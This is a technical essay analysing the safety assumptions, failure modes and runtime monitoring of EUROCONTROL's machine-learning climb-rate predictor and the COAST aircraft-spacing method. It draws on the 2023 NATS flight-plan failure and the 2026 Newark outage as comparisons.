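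Interference is a smaller threat to EUROCONTROL's climb predictor than to models that take live positions. None of its ten inputs is a position report, so false positions could affect it only through the training data, or by making Curtain recalculate trajectories that were correct.

Researchers test models on faulty inputs, but often in a way that does not test A-02. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) presents AeroSense, which predicts traffic flow from the states of individual aircraft, and tests it by removing aircraft at random and adding random noise to the states of the rest. Random errors partly cancel. If 100 aircraft each have an independent error of one mile, the error in their average position is about a tenth of a mile, but if interference shifts all of them one mile to the east, the average is wrong by the full mile. A model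 that tolerates random noise can therefore still fail badly when many aircraft have the same error.

None of these studies counts runs of errors in a predictor in daily service, so they cannot show how often A-02 would fail, but they do make "cannot occur" untenable as a general claim.

### One process and one pool of memory

A-01 concerns a fault in which nothing gets computed, so it produces no wrong rates. A program needs memory, processor time and disk space. If the predictor uses up the memory, Curtain cannot get any either, because both run in the same process. The fault can also affect the flight-planning and flow systems and PREDICT, another Network Manager system that relies on Curtain, because they run on the same virtual machines.

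The developers accepted this arrangement for speed. The model returns a rate for one height band at a time, so a single climb may need many predictions. If a climb crosses ten bands and each request to a separate server takes 1 millisecond, sending the requests one after another adds 10 milliseconds to each trajectory. Over 300 million trajectories, EASA's rough daily total, the waiting alone would occupy about 35 processes around the clock. A call within the same process takes a tiny fraction of the time of a server request.

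The drawback of running the predictor inside Curtain is that no process boundary separates them. If the predictor ran as a separate process on the same machine, the operating system could cap its memory and restart it without touching Curtain, and a crash would be contained. Calls to it would be slower than calls inside Curtain but much faster than calls over a network. EASA compares the chosen design only with a server reached over a network and does not say whether the team considered a separate process on the same machine.

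The model's arithmetic is unlikely to cause exhaustion. A network with the six layers that EASA lists needs about half a million multiplications for each rate, which is far more than a table lookup but modest for servers with 36 processors each. A memory leak in the library is a more plausible cause. Updates also carry some risk, because creating a new predictor means moving several lookup tables in memory while the old predictor is still there. The library can instead swap two predictors that are already loaded, which avoids a delay at the switch but requires memory for both.

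Once the resources are exhausted, the BADA fallback (R-01) fails as it does after a crash, because Curtain has stopped and can't look up the rate. The only remaining safeguards are load tests before release (R-11), an alarm when predictions take too long (R-09), and monitoring of memory, disk and processors (R-12).

Switching to BADA early, while predictions were merely slow, could still help. But none of the 18 requirements forces Curtain to stop using a slow predictor. R-09 requires only an alarm, and R-05, which calls for rules on when to use the alternative calculation, applies only to incorrect flight plan data.

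### How much load to test for

A load test needs a target, and the 100 requests a second in R-17 are far below EASA's average of about 3,470 trajectories a second. Busy hours and several height bands in each climb would raise the load further.

Both figures could be right, because R-17 may apply to each copy of the Profiler and may also leave out simulations. According to EASA, 5 million position reports arrive each day, or about 58 a second. If each caused one recalculation, 100 requests a second would cover them, and most of the 300 million would have to come from simulations of flow measures and other work. Neither Krastev nor EASA gives these explanations, or any other, in the published text.

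The gap matters for A-01 because, if R-17 covers the whole system, a test at 100 requests a second would apply about 3% of the predictor's average load. The load also comes in bursts. When an airport changes the runway in use, the software recomputes the trajectories of all the flights concerned. Widespread interference with satellite navigation might cause a similar burst if false positions made many flights appear to leave their computed paths.

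The defences against exhaustion have a further weakness on paper, because R-09, R-11 and R-12 are not among the ten requirements that EUROCONTROL would add permanently to the baseline safety case. Leaving out the load tests makes sense if they are a one-time task, but the timing alarm and the resource monitoring must keep running to be useful. The baseline may already require equivalent monitoring, but Krastev does not say so.

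A-01 also describes a common-cause failure. The team found that the change does not affect the baseline's list of common-cause failures, which is consistent with A-01 only if that list already includes resource exhaustion.

### A long record and one flight plan

According to A-03, Curtain may fail to compute an alternative rate for some flights but never for all, because the older function has worked reliably for years. A long record is good evidence about the kinds of input the software has already processed. On 28 August 2023, software with such a record, which used no machine learning, stopped because of one flight plan.

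The NATS software extracted the UK part of each flight from the plans that the Network Manager sent. An independent panel investigated for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. According to its *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly and complied fully with the international rules. The Network Manager converted it to the European format and, as usual, added waypoints along the route.

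The NATS software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because the Network Manager had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software computed a route that left UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.

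The backup took over at once, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself too. Both systems were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff had to enter flight data by hand at seven terminals, which cut capacity from the usual 800 plans an hour in busy periods to about 60. The Network Manager limited flights through UK airspace to 360 an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour from 13:00, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

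The two systems ran the same software on identical hardware, with separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms. This arrangement served its main purpose of protecting NATS against a broken machine or a lost connection, but any input that stopped one system would also stop the other.

Before that day the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this fault. At 30,000 flights a day, that is about 500 days of European traffic, so a record of "years" for the older climb calculation is not obviously much longer. The 300 million daily trajectories add less to that record than they seem to, because many of them repeat the calculation for the same flight. NATS found that the failure needed four conditions at once, including two waypoints with the same code on either side of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan, and that earlier flights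 on the same route had never met all four.

The case also counts against the reason given for A-02, that testing will reveal design faults. NATS had foreseen duplicate waypoint names and put them in its design document. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the code, and neither company's tests exposed the omission. Both companies maintained that tests before operation could not reasonably have found such a rare combination. The CAA panel expected more, and recommended that NATS review how it assures its software. If tests can miss an omission in ordinary code with a written requirement to test against, they are a weaker safeguard for a model that has no specification of its correct answers.

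Restarting did not help either. The system that forwarded plans kept the faulty one at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that processing had finished. Each time engineers restored the connection, it sent the same plan again and the processor shut down again. The engineers found the cause and moved the plan aside only after NATS called in the manufacturer, more than four hours into the failure. The crash described in the previous section, in which a restarted Profiler picks up the same flight, would follow the same pattern.

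A-03 could still hold despite these events. If Curtain confines a failed table lookup to the flight concerned, the software can keep working for the others and the assumption holds. But it would then hold because of the error handling, and the age of the function would have little to do with it. NATS stopped everything because its software could not tell whether the error was confined to one flight plan, and skipping that plan while processing the rest might have let other corrupt data through. Neither Krastev nor EASA describes what Curtain does when the older calculation fails.

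The long record also belongs to the old version of Curtain, which the developers then modified, and an unused backup can decay unnoticed. BADA may avoid the second problem because the learned model takes a BADA-based climb rate as one of its inputs. If Curtain keeps computing that rate for every flight, the fallback will run all day and its faults will show quickly. If the learned rates instead replace the BADA rates in the stored trajectories, the model will receive its own earlier output in place of the BADA rates it received in training. That would change an input for every flight from the first day, and A-02 excludes this sort of shift. EASA does not say which design EUROCONTROL intended.

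### Running on the backup

A backup can also fail while in use. On 21 September 2026 the Philadelphia facility that handles Newark's traffic lost its data lines, leaving controllers without radar or communications for hours. *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems* (Funk, 2026) reports that no commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 in the morning until just after 5:20 in the afternoon. The FAA launched SMART, its machine-learning tool for traffic managers, on the same day, but the outage was apparently unrelated.

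The Los Angeles Times' *Flights disrupted across the U.S. Northeast due to technical problems* (2026) gives the first explanation, that a circuit on the main line failed that morning and workers found the backup fibre already cut when the system tried to switch over. A later Reuters report, *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*, corrects the order of events. Error messages had appeared on the main circuit the day before, and the FAA had moved to the backup so that its contractor could look for the fault. On 21 September a construction contractor for New Jersey Transit accidentally cut the backup line, which was carrying the traffic. Airlines delayed or cancelled about 9,500 US flights that day.

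The corrected version describes a different weakness from the British one. No single event disabled both lines, and the backup worked when the FAA needed it, but from then on the facility had no further backup. If a line breaks once in 1,000 days on average, relying on it alone carries a 0.1% risk of failure over a day and about 3% over a month. The risk therefore depends as much on how long the main system is out of use as on how reliable the backup is.

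For Curtain, the equivalent is a predictor that EUROCONTROL has switched off, perhaps for months while it collects enough flights of a new type to retrain the model. BADA would then be the only source of rates, as it was before the change, so the risk would be no greater than it was then. But the Network Manager would no longer have the second source that R-01 seems to imply, and any fault in the BADA calculation would go straight into the trajectories.

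### The case for stating them anyway

Recording A-02 was much better than leaving the assumption hidden, because it told whoever might put the predictor into service what they would have to show. Much of that work needs only data that EUROCONTROL already has. Developers could leave one aircraft type or one airport out of the training data and measure the error on it, or train on flights up to the end of 2019 and test on the summer of 2020. They could also replace "cannot occur" with a testable limit, such as a maximum error rate for every aircraft type, airline and airport, and use BADA instead of the predictor for any group that exceeds it.

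A-03 becomes more credible after a failure if the operator removes the cause. NATS added filters that stop the same combination of waypoints from reaching its processor. The UK transport secretary's *Written statement to Parliament* (Haigh, 2024) reported the panel's view that the same circumstances were unlikely ever to recur, and that the outcome would now be different if they did. Because this does not cover other unusual flight plans, the panel also asked NATS to review where it uses different software in its main and backup systems. NATS has such diversity for radar and for radio communication with aircraft, but regards it as expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any provider that has it for flight plan processing.

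The strongest reply is that demand data have other safeguards later in the process. Controllers separate aircraft using their displays, regardless of the forecast. Once a flight has departed, the flow system can use position reports to correct the flight's predicted trajectory. Even the complete loss of automatic processing in the UK led to no reported safety occurrence, because staff reduced traffic to what they could handle. A run of wrong climb rates would therefore be far more likely to cause delays or an unexpectedly busy sector than a collision.

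These safeguards are weaker against errors that many flights share. Position reports correct the predictions for flights already in the air, but departure slots apply to flights still on the ground, whose trajectories depend entirely on the prediction. If the predicted count is too high, somebody may question the resulting delays. If it is too low, flow managers see an ordinary hour with spare capacity, and the first sign of trouble may be a controller with more aircraft than expected.

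## Detecting a wrong, late or missing prediction

Under R-01, Curtain keeps the older BADA calculation as a fallback. Staff can look at only a small share of the trajectories, so software has to trigger the switch to it. Any of these events could be the trigger: the predictor returns nothing, returns a rate too late, reports an error itself, or returns a believable rate that a separate check finds to be wrong. Safety engineers use a similar list to look for software failures. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives guidewords such as omission, late and value (the output has the wrong content). It adds that a lost function is usually easier to detect than an erroneous one.

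Krastev's requirements cover the four events unevenly.

| Event | Requirement | What the requirement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No rate arrives | None of its own | How Curtain recognises that no rate is coming |
| The rate arrives late | R-09: measure the response time and raise an alarm at a threshold | The threshold, and what happens after the alarm |
| The predictor reports an error | R-02: return an error code if the predictor can detect an incorrect prediction | How the predictor would detect one |
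| A believable rate is wrong | R-03: Curtain must have means to detect it; R-04: Curtain checks the rate against set criteria; R-10: tests refine the validity threshold | The criteria and the threshold |

Neither Krastev nor EASA gives the criteria, any threshold or the rules for switching that R-05 calls for. R-04 and R-10 apply to wrong flight plans, traffic counts and radar codes, but R-05 covers only flight plans. Under a strict reading, Curtain would check the rates behind a traffic count but have no rule for what to do when a rate fails the check.

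### No answer or a late one

Curtain calls the predictor inside its own process, so a call that never returns also stops Curtain, and any code placed after the call to time it never runs. A separate thread with a clock could detect the delay but could not safely stop the stuck function without ending the whole process. A call that returns promptly without a rate is much easier to handle, because Curtain can go straight to BADA for that flight.

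A late answer matters because requests queue. R-17 sets a load of 100 requests a second, so a single copy of the predictor that handles one request at a time has 10 milliseconds for each. If a memory shortage slows it to 12 milliseconds, it finishes about 83 requests a second, and the queue grows by about 1,000 a minute. Someone who takes five minutes to respond to the R-09 alarm would find 5,000 requests waiting. The alarm threshold should therefore be below 10 milliseconds, and Curtain should switch to BADA without waiting for a person. It could, for example, use BADA for every flight after ten slow answers in a row and retry the predictor a few minutes later.

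### Errors the predictor reports

The software library that EASA describes could help with R-02. Its configuration lists the input fields and can include checks on the inputs and output, so the library could return an error code for a rate outside a set range. However, the setting that replaces invalid inputs can hide a failure.

If a flight plan lists a departure airport that the library does not recognize, and the library substitutes the average latitude and longitude from the training data, the network computes a rate for a flight from a point that may have no airport near it. The rate looks normal and the call returns successfully, so Curtain has no error code to act on. The service keeps running, but the fault that the library found is hidden from every later component.

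The library could avoid this by naming any replaced input when it returns a rate. Curtain could then accept some replacements and use BADA for others. When EUROCONTROL's team scrambled the airline in the climb data, predictions got worse by less than a quarter as much as when it scrambled the aircraft type, so a rate based on a substitute airline may be good enough, but one based on a substitute aircraft type probably is not. Counting replacements would also help, because a sudden rise would suggest a fault in the incoming data.

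A prediction can be doubtful even when all the inputs are valid. EUROCONTROL's network returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty, but other climb models give a range. The model in *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (2023) generates many possible thrust profiles and runs them through BADA to produce a range of climbs. On average, 97.2% of the test data lay within bounds meant to contain 95%, so the bounds were, if anything, slightly too wide. A predictor like this could satisfy R-02 by returning an error code whenever the range is too wide to be useful.

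The best way to estimate the range depends on how much data is available. Hodgkin and colleagues compared deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several neural networks, with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that often works well with little data. The ensembles did best for the Boeing 737-800 and Airbus A320, each with more than 20,000 training trajectories, while the Gaussian processes were generally better for rare types. Using one method for the whole fleet would be a poor choice because flagging matters most for rare types.

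A predictor can also be wrong without reporting greater uncertainty. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes this problem in models that predict the movements of road traffic. In unfamiliar conditions, their forecasts stay plausible and their reported uncertainty does not rise, but their accuracy collapses. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating mission-critical engineering, argues that the uncertainty estimates of learned components in general get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most. R-02 is therefore useful for some errors, but Curtain also needs a check from outside the predictor.

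### Comparing the learned rate with BADA

The obvious outside check is to compare the learned rate with BADA's and reject it if the two differ by more than a set amount. Neither Krastev nor EASA says that EUROCONTROL chose this check. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the check would behave.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 climbing flights, the learned climb rate is exactly right for 980 and badly wrong for 20. Among the 980, it differs from the rate it is compared with by up to 300 feet a minute for 700 flights (100 on average), by 300 to 600 for 180 flights (450 on average), and by more than 600 for 100 flights (900 on average). Among the 20, the same three groups contain 4, 6 and 10 flights.

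| Largest difference allowed | Wrong rates caught | Wrong rates missed | Right rates rejected | Share of the accuracy gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet a minute | 16 | 4 | 280 | 71% |
| 600 feet a minute | 10 | 10 | 100 | 37% |

The tighter setting misses fewer errors but needlessly sends 280 flights back to BADA. The looser setting rejects only about a tenth of the correct rates but still loses more than a third of the gain. The loss is so large because the check rejects the learned rates that differ most from BADA, which are also the ones that improve on it most.

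The flight from the earlier example actually climbs at 1,850 feet a minute. If the predictor returns 1,850 and BADA returns 1,200, the difference is 650 and the check rejects the correct rate at both settings. The path computed at 1,200 feet a minute misses High, so the check brings back an error that the predictor had removed.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider has to show. At the looser setting, 10 of the 110 rejected rates were wrong, so switching to BADA helps at most 10 flights and harms 100. On accuracy alone, keeping the learned rate would be better. But a flight returned to BADA gets the trajectory it would have had before the change, while a wrong learned rate may cause an error that the old system would not have made. A provider that must show that no flight gets worse service than before might accept 100 needless reversions to avoid 10 new errors. R-10 allows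 either choice. Tests on past flights could also show which rate was more accurate for each aircraft type when the two differed widely, and Curtain could switch only for types where BADA usually did better.

The comparison is also not fully independent, because the predictor takes the BADA-based rate as an input. A BADA entry that is too low may make the learned rate too low as well, and the two wrong rates may agree closely enough to pass the check.

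### Physical limits

A check can test whether the aircraft could physically climb at the predicted rate, without using BADA's climb rates. At a steady speed, the rate of climb is the spare thrust (thrust minus drag) multiplied by the speed and divided by the weight. An aircraft weighing 600 kilonewtons (about 61 tonnes) with 40 kilonewtons of spare thrust at 150 metres a second climbs at 10 metres a second, or about 1,970 feet a minute. Engineers would set an upper limit by assuming the lightest plausible weight and the most spare thrust. At the same speed, a weight of 450 kilonewtons and spare thrust of 60 kilonewtons would give a limit of about 3,940 feet a minute. The limit must be lower at higher altitudes, because engines produce less thrust in thin air.

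A limit of this kind would catch a climb rate of 9,000 feet a minute, perhaps from a corrupted input. No lower limit would be as useful, because crews can climb as slowly as they like and controllers often ask for a slow climb. The rate of 1,000 feet a minute that hid the example flight from High would pass any physical check.

EUROCONTROL's published climb-rate limit for training data is probably a misprint. According to EASA, the team removed every training sample with a climb rate above 1,000 feet a minute as physically unrealistic, which took out about 0.1% of 400 million samples. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, so a cut-off at 1,000 would have removed a large part of the data. A limit of 10,000 would fit the description better. The same chapter has at least one other wrong figure, giving 5% of 370 million samples as 25 million instead of 18.5 million. Copying the printed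 limit into Curtain would send many ordinary climbs to BADA.

### Checking whether a flight is unusual

Another approach is to examine the flight before using its prediction. An operational design domain monitor tests whether conditions are within the range for which engineers designed and validated the model. It usually applies written rules, such as a list of known aircraft types. Out-of-distribution detection instead compares the inputs with the training data and rejects those that differ too much. The coverage function in EUROCONTROL's spacing tool is not a check of this kind, because engineers fix it before use and it does not check for errors during operation.

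In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's approach. Their domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were normal for an approach. The out-of-distribution detector measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. The team also added a model-scope monitor, which rejected an image if the network's internal values just before the output fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

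The network was wrong on about 447 of 2,212 test images, or 20%. Together the three monitors caught about 215 of these errors, nearly half, but they also rejected about 688 images that the network got right. The network was still wrong on about 232 of the 1,309 images that passed, or 18%. Rejecting the same number at random would have left the error rate at 20%, so the monitors improved it very little for the number of images they rejected. The domain monitor and the out-of-distribution detector were each barely better than chance. The model-scope monitor had the best trade-off, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

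The out-of-distribution detector looked much stronger on images the team had deliberately damaged, but partly because it rejected nearly everything. With medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network still handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues used a simple detector to illustrate the principle, so a better one might perform better. They conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good inputs for safety-critical use.

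The climb predictor should be easier to monitor, since it takes ten values per prediction instead of an image. Curtain could look up how often the aircraft type and airport appear in the training data. It would also need to check combinations of values, because a small turboprop and a height of 39,000 feet may both occur in the data but never together.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method that handles such combinations. The method scores a new state by its closeness to each recorded state and counts it as inside the domain if the combined score is above a threshold. The team, at the German aerospace centre DLR, tested it on data from a collision-avoidance system that has a vertical and a horizontal part. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known domain,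 but it recognised only 59% of the states inside the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. These figures are not estimates of how often it would reject real flights, because the test states were artificial and many were far from any recorded one.

In another test, a simpler boundary drawn around all the data wrongly accepted 55% of the states from a region that the team had left out, compared with 4% for the new method. However, without shortcuts, the new method has to compare each new state with every recorded one. With 600,000 recorded states and ten inputs, that takes about 6 million multiplications, about twelve times as many as the climb predictor needs to predict one rate.

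### Errors inside the domain

Christensen and colleagues warn that their method shows where data are dense, and that dense data do not make those conditions safe. A model can fail on inputs that look normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a European traffic sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. A monitor that checks only for foreign signs would let it through, because the sign belongs to the domain. Rare aircraft types in climb data pose the same problem.

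*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an image looks valid and the network answers confidently but has not detected the features it normally relies on. The paper builds on EASA's guidance, which calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. It proposes checking that representation and discarding the prediction if the necessary features are missing.

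None of these monitors would help on an unusually hot day, because the climb predictor receives no temperature data and nothing inside it would look different. A domain monitor could catch the problem if it received a weather forecast separately, but someone would first have to know that heat affects climb. If an airline changes its climb speed, there may be no outside warning, because the aircraft, route and registration stay the same.

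Errors of this kind show up only when someone compares predictions with what the aircraft did. The flow system could calculate each flight's actual climb rate from its position reports and track the errors. Guo and Su treat error monitoring as a problem of detecting a change in a sequence as early as possible. Their method learns the normal pattern of a road traffic model's errors and raises an alarm when it changes, with mathematical limits on the detection delay and the rate of false alarms. It reduced the delay on three sets of real driving data.

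Averaging errors over many flights can reveal the 5% bias from the earlier example, which no threshold for single flights would catch. At a true rate of 1,850 feet a minute, the bias is about 92 feet a minute. If errors are independent and scatter by about 300 feet a minute from flight to flight, their average over 900 flights scatters by only about 10, so a shift of 92 stands out. The whole network supplies 900 departures in under an hour, but an aircraft type that makes up 2% of traffic needs a day and a half, and all its flights in that time have a wrong predicted trajectory.

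### Run-time assurance

Together, the requirements resemble a pattern that aerospace engineers call run-time assurance. A trusted monitor checks a component that engineers cannot fully verify, and switches to a trusted alternative when it detects a problem. *GURU* traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a simple verified controller takes over as a system nears the edge of its safe range. In Curtain, the predictor is the monitored component, the checks in R-03 and R-04 are the monitor, the rules in R-05 control the switch, and BADA is the alternative.

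Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that backing up a complex function with a monitor, a switch and an alternative works in aviation, but they doubt that this pattern carries over easily to machine learning. In civil aircraft, engineers assign each function a level, from A (the most rigorous) to E, that sets how rigorous its development must be. The pattern allows the complex function to meet level C if the monitor, the switch and the alternative all meet level A. The monitor must also detect every failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that separating the parts could keep failures from disabling the monitor, but they are not sure that anyone can meet the detection requirement for a learned model.

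EUROCONTROL's design meets neither condition. The predictor and the checks share one process, so a crash in the predictor also stops the checks. R-13 sets a single software assurance level for the flight-planning and flow systems, and no requirement specifies more rigour for the checks than for the predictor. The team had no duty to follow the pattern because it was writing for a flow-management service, where a failure is less dangerous than in an aircraft. Still, R-03 and R-04 do not give the protection the pattern gives in an aircraft.

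One objection is that many monitors are learned models themselves. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained deep-learning models to forecast whether an aircraft taxiing on a runway would stray more than 5 metres from the centreline. Such a monitor can avoid flagging harmless errors because it forecasts danger to the whole system instead of checking each output of the learned component. But it is also a neural network that needs its own assurance, which is why Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison.

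Curtain could use the same idea without another network by computing the trajectory twice, once with the learned rate and once with BADA's, and comparing the sectors each one crosses. In the earlier example, learned rates of 1,500 and 1,850 feet a minute both take the flight into High, so a difference between them would not matter. A rate of 1,000 keeps it out, so Curtain would treat a difference between 1,000 and either of those rates as a disagreement to resolve. This would cut needless reversions, but it could double the trajectory computation and would not show which rate is right.

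The monitor may also share a failure with the component it checks. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving a monitor inputs that the learned component's own software has prepared. If the climb library replaces an unknown aircraft type and Curtain's check uses the replacement, the check will test the wrong aircraft. Curtain should therefore check the original flight data. A separate source of information would avoid more shared failures, but Fenn and colleagues cite critics who argue that the main system will surely have better sensors than its monitor. BADA has the same weakness because it is the less accurate method.

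Fenn and colleagues also point out that a monitor can grow until it needs as much assurance as the component it watches. If the monitor has to weigh several uncertain signals to decide when to switch, assuring it may be at least as hard as assuring the original model. A monitor that subtracts two rates and compares the difference with a threshold avoids this problem, since an engineer can verify its code in an afternoon. The hard part is then choosing a threshold that catches enough errors without rejecting most of the good rates.

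*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) offers a partial answer, because its safety guarantee does not require a good detector. The paper adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction. In the method's simplest form, an engineer collects 99 past flights on which the predictor was badly wrong, scores each for how suspicious it looked, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next bad error comes from the same mix of flights, it has a 5 in 100 chance of scoring below the threshold and going undetected. This holds even if the score is useless, but a useless score would also reject about 95% of the good rates. At the 2% error rate in the BADA example, the engineer would need about 5,000 flights with known outcomes to find 99 bad ones, and an archive can easily supply that many.

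Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway, with a network that had learned only from images of clear mornings. When rain started after 20 seconds, the network's estimates degraded at once and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. With a calibrated monitor and a planned fallback, the system met its safety target with few false alarms. Calibration took far fewer images than training the network, but it required examples of the new conditions.

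A larger error limit means that the system must leave more room for error in normal operation, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often. Sinha and colleagues also insist that the fallback itself must be safe, since a drone that lands whenever its camera fails may come down on a road. Curtain's fallback is safer because it can return to BADA for any flight without putting an aircraft in danger.

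The guarantee depends on future errors resembling past ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a shift in the data may not make a system unsafe at once but may invalidate the calibration behind a run-time threshold. If EUROCONTROL tuned the R-10 threshold on flights from 2019 and an airline then introduced a new aircraft type, errors on that type might all score below the threshold. EUROCONTROL would have to repeat the tests with flights of the new type. Until it had enough of them, the safest rule would be to use BADA for all flights of that type.

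## Conservative models for aircraft spacing

EUROCONTROL's COAST method for spacing landing aircraft applies a similar rule without waiting for a failure. For each pair of arrivals, the spacing tool uses either a learned model or a simpler, more cautious one, depending on how well the learned model performed on similar pairs in past data. By contrast, Curtain, as its developers planned it in 2021, would use the learned rate by default and switch to BADA only after an error or a failed check.

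De Petris and colleagues at EUROCONTROL and two companies, Euranova and Wake Prediction Technologies, present the method as a general recipe for safety-critical predictions. It combines a learned model of average behaviour, a learned safety margin, a test of where the model and margin are good enough, a fallback, and a selector that chooses between the learned prediction and the fallback. The last step is to test the whole chain on data that none of its parts has used.

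### From seconds to miles

To place its marks on the controller's display, the tool has to predict how long the following aircraft will take to fly its last few miles. In an example from *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (Llobet Lopez, 2021), an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles in 122 seconds in a light headwind and in 141 seconds in a strong one. Keeping aircraft 122 seconds apart in the strong wind allows a shorter gap, 4.6 miles according to the slides. At the ground speed implied by 141 seconds, about 128 knots, the gap would be 4.3 miles, so the 4.6-mile gap and the 141-second flight time are probably for different winds.

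The result is the final target distance. The initial target distance is longer because the leader slows down first. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* shows an Airbus A340 slowing from 160 to 135 knots while the A319 behind it still flies at 160. If the A340 flies its last four miles at 135 knots, the A319 covers about 4.7 miles in the same time, and the gap shrinks by about 0.7 miles. The tool calculates the initial distance from the final one, so an error in the final distance carries over to the initial one.

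### Three reference times

Aircraft spaced exactly 5 miles apart do not all land 122 seconds apart, because crews fly the approach at different speeds. To account for this spread, COAST's engineers collect the spacing times that today's distance minima produce at the airport in light wind. For each aircraft type, they take the median, the 10th percentile and the 1st percentile of these times. EASA's design target for the final mark is that, in any wind, at most 50%, 10% and 1% of pairs fall below these three values respectively.

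Suppose the three reference times are 122, 114 and 106 seconds. A tool that matched only the median could still be worse than today's practice. If a strong, gusty wind doubled the spread of flying times, half of the pairs would still land at least 122 seconds apart, but about 11% would land less than 106 seconds apart, up from 1%.

The 50% target allows half of aircraft pairs to fall below the median, as half do today. EASA describes the strategy as "as safe as before", and the targets reproduce the present distribution, including any risk in it.

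### An average and a margin

Let *x* be the tool's data on a pair of aircraft, such as their types, the airline and the wind, and let *y* be the distance the pair turns out to need. The predictive model is a function *f* trained to minimize the average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)². Its predictions are close to the average distance that similar pairs need, so they are too low about half the time.

COAST uses a set of time-to-fly models, one for each of several distances from the threshold. One model, for example, predicts how long an aircraft takes to fly the last 2 kilometres. Each is an ElasticNet, a linear model trained with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. The tool interpolates between their predictions to find the distance that matches a required time.

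The buffer model *b* then predicts how much to add. The tool makes an error when

*f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) < *y*,

that is, when the spacing is too short even with the buffer. If the service provider accepts an error rate of 2%, the buffer model aims at the 0.98 quantile of *y* − *f*(*x*), the value that 98% of the shortfalls stay below. The usual way to train a model for that quantile is to charge it 0.98 for each unit by which it is too low and 0.02 for each unit by which it is too high. A shortfall then costs 49 times as much as an equal excess, and training pushes the output up until only about one case in fifty falls short. COAST's buffer models use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left.

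A fixed buffer would be simpler, but it would leave some aircraft types with too little room more often than others. Suppose half of the arrivals are A320s and half are turboprops, with normally distributed prediction errors whose standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.20 miles. A fixed buffer of 0.35 miles meets the 2% target overall, but 4% of turboprops get too little room and almost no A320s do. Separate buffers of 0.10 miles for A320s and 0.41 miles for turboprops meet the target for each type and shorten the A320 buffer by 0.25 miles.

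De Petris and colleagues note that one model could predict the whole distance directly. They keep the expected behaviour and the allowance for variation separate so that engineers can inspect each one.

Ideally, each stage uses a separate set of flights: one to train the predictive models, another to train the buffers, a third for the coverage functions and the conservative models, and a fourth for the final check. COAST uses three sets, because the predictive and buffer models share one. If a predictive model has partly memorised its training flights, its errors on them are too small, and buffers trained on the same flights are too small as well. The coverage functions, calculated on other flights, should then reject more groups, which reduces landing capacity but does not affect the safety target.

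### Which groups pass

A coverage function is a yes-or-no test for a group of pairs, such as all landings by one aircraft type. It equals 1 if

P( *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) < *y*, given that *x* is in the group ) < *α*,

where *α* is the acceptable error rate, and 0 otherwise. For the final mark, the groups are surface wind conditions, runways, the follower's aircraft type, its airline, and a combination of distance minimum, runway occupancy time, wake category and headwind. Experts on approach operations chose them.

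Nobody knows the true probability, so engineers estimate it from landings the models have not seen. According to EASA, a group's observed error rate must be below the target, within a small tolerance, and the upper end of the confidence interval must be below the target plus another tolerance. EASA states neither the tolerances nor the confidence level. The figures below use a one-sided 95% bound and the strictest target, 1%.

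Suppose an aircraft type has 300 landings in the data and no failures. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have no failures in 300 landings only 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 1% and the type just passes. Without a tolerance, a type with fewer than 299 landings could not pass even with no failures. A single failure in 300 landings raises the bound to about 1.6%.

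Suppose another type has 25 failures in 3,000 landings, a rate of 0.83%. There is far more evidence for this type, and its rate is under the target, but the bound is between 1.1% and 1.2%, depending on the formula. The type passes with a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points but fails with 0.1, in which case its pairs go to the conservative models.

The next table shows how the amount of data affects a model whose true error rate is half the target, when there is no tolerance.

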